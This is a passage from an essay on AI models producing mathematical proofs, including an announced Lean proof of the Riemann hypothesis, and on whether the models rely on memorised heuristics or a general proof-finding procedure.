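Moshkovitz's husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, predicts in passages that thezvi quotes that some people will dismiss the 372 problems in the October release as glorified contest puzzles. He replies that mathematicians, including his wife, had spent much of their careers on them. That is a good answer to doubts about how hard the problems were, but it doesn't show how the model solved them. Moshkovitz's analysis is better evidence of that, and it will become stronger if other researchers start to use the new code for their own problems.

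### The decisive step in the Riemann proof

Before the proof appeared, many mathematicians expected that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take new ideas. Terence Tao said in a March interview that a proof would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas, as quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In October he suggested that humans and AI might prove it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

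Levent Alpöge started from Stepanov's 1969 argument, which limits how many solutions certain equations can have. You construct a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution, just as (x − 3)^10 is zero ten times at 3. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repetitions, so if each solution counts as ten zeros, there are at most ten solutions. Derivatives show how many times a zero repeats, but whole numbers have no useful derivative, so this idea of multiplicity does not carry over to them directly.

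Alpöge writes that he guided the work by analogy with a simpler problem that combined two different ideas, one of them new. The analogy led him and Claude to chains of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates multiplicity. For a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, or 1,000 links when *X* is a million. Alpöge expects this line to astonish other mathematicians.

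He also warns that his account of the parts Claude worked out may be wrong. It comes from a machine-written summary, and he says in a footnote that it "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The Lean proof is correct either way, but it doesn't show which step was decisive or who thought of it.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a guide to the Lean code, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood transformations of it. The estimate combines the chains with two established parts of number theory: Galois representations and bounds of a kind used in Iwasawa theory. On this description, the proof looks more like the new connection Tao mentioned than a new type of mathematics. Specialists may revise that view once they can read a full account.

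### What a finished proof leaves out

A proof records only the steps that worked, usually in a different order from the search that found them. According to Willison, OpenAI kept the reasoning traces for its August results private and published a document in which the model reconstructs how it developed each proof. Yuen found the reconstruction for his problem "interesting but opaque". Such reconstructions may be no more reliable than Claude's account of how it adds numbers.

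The failures are unreported too. Henry Wilton, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, thinks serious scientific discussion of these tools should require companies to disclose their failure rates and how they choose problems.

Experts also have to judge originality after seeing the answer. Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a completed proof obvious. Wood points out that the model's paper on unit distances did not cite closely related work. Readers would assume that a human author who left out this work had come up with the ideas independently, but the model had probably seen it in training. The model may have either remembered or rederived an idea that a specialist recognises, and even an idea that nobody recognises may come from a paper that few people have read.

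### Three readings of the evidence

A large store of techniques, a long search and strict checking may be enough to produce these proofs. This is close to what Tao called "artificial general cleverness" in December 2025, before any of the proofs existed. Yuen's account, Sauer's trick and the ingredients of the unit distance proof all fit this explanation.

It also fits one of the few published records of a search. In August, while working on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude improved a known result about how many zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line, where all the nontrivial zeros would lie if the hypothesis were true. Anthropic reports that a coordinating agent launched 60 others, that 58 of them ran, and that only two contributed core ideas. Whenever an agent claimed a theorem, the coordinator sent the claim to referee agents with instructions to find the error. The resulting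 paper, *More than two thirds of the zeta zeros on the critical line*, builds on an older method by Hugh Montgomery and notes that only one side of his argument had needed the Riemann hypothesis.

But describing the system as a store of techniques and a search doesn't explain how it chooses what to try. There are about 8 × 10^17 ways to choose five techniques from a store of 10,000. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that a typical October result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens. Even at one token per combination, 20 million tokens would cover only one combination in 40 billion. The model must therefore rule out nearly all combinations without trying them. It could do this with a huge number of heuristics that link features of a problem to promising techniques, or with a general way of analysing what a problem requires. The finished proof would look the same in either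 case.

The systems may instead have learned a general, if fallible, procedure for finding proofs. Shankar's description of the chain of thought seems to fit this, as does their success on hundreds of problems across most areas of mathematics. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in August that Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math*. The systems could still have such a procedure, since most mathematicians who prove theorems don't found new branches either.

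Memorised heuristics are hard to distinguish from a general procedure because much of the procedure may itself consist of them. "Look for a counterexample" and "let the degree grow" are short, reusable rules, much like "look for an invariant". The more abstract such rules become, the more a large collection of them resembles a procedure.

Some people would say that the distinction fails at this level because human mathematicians also reuse tricks. Sauer repeats the common saying that each mathematician has only a few. Daniel Litt compares the unit distance result to Dvir's proof of the Kakeya conjecture over finite fields and Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, two human proofs that settled well-known problems with short, clever arguments. If recombining known techniques were a sign of memorised heuristics, a good deal of admired human work would show it too.

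This is a strong objection to judging a system's learning by the ingredients of its proofs, but it does not show that the two kinds of learning are the same. Nanda and colleagues could tell them apart in a network that added numbers, because they could inspect its internals and watch one replace the other. Mathematicians also sometimes invent the technique they need, as Dehn did with his invariant. The new sieve and Moshkovitz's "Hadamard with a noise test" are the best candidates so far for techniques invented by a machine, though on a smaller scale.
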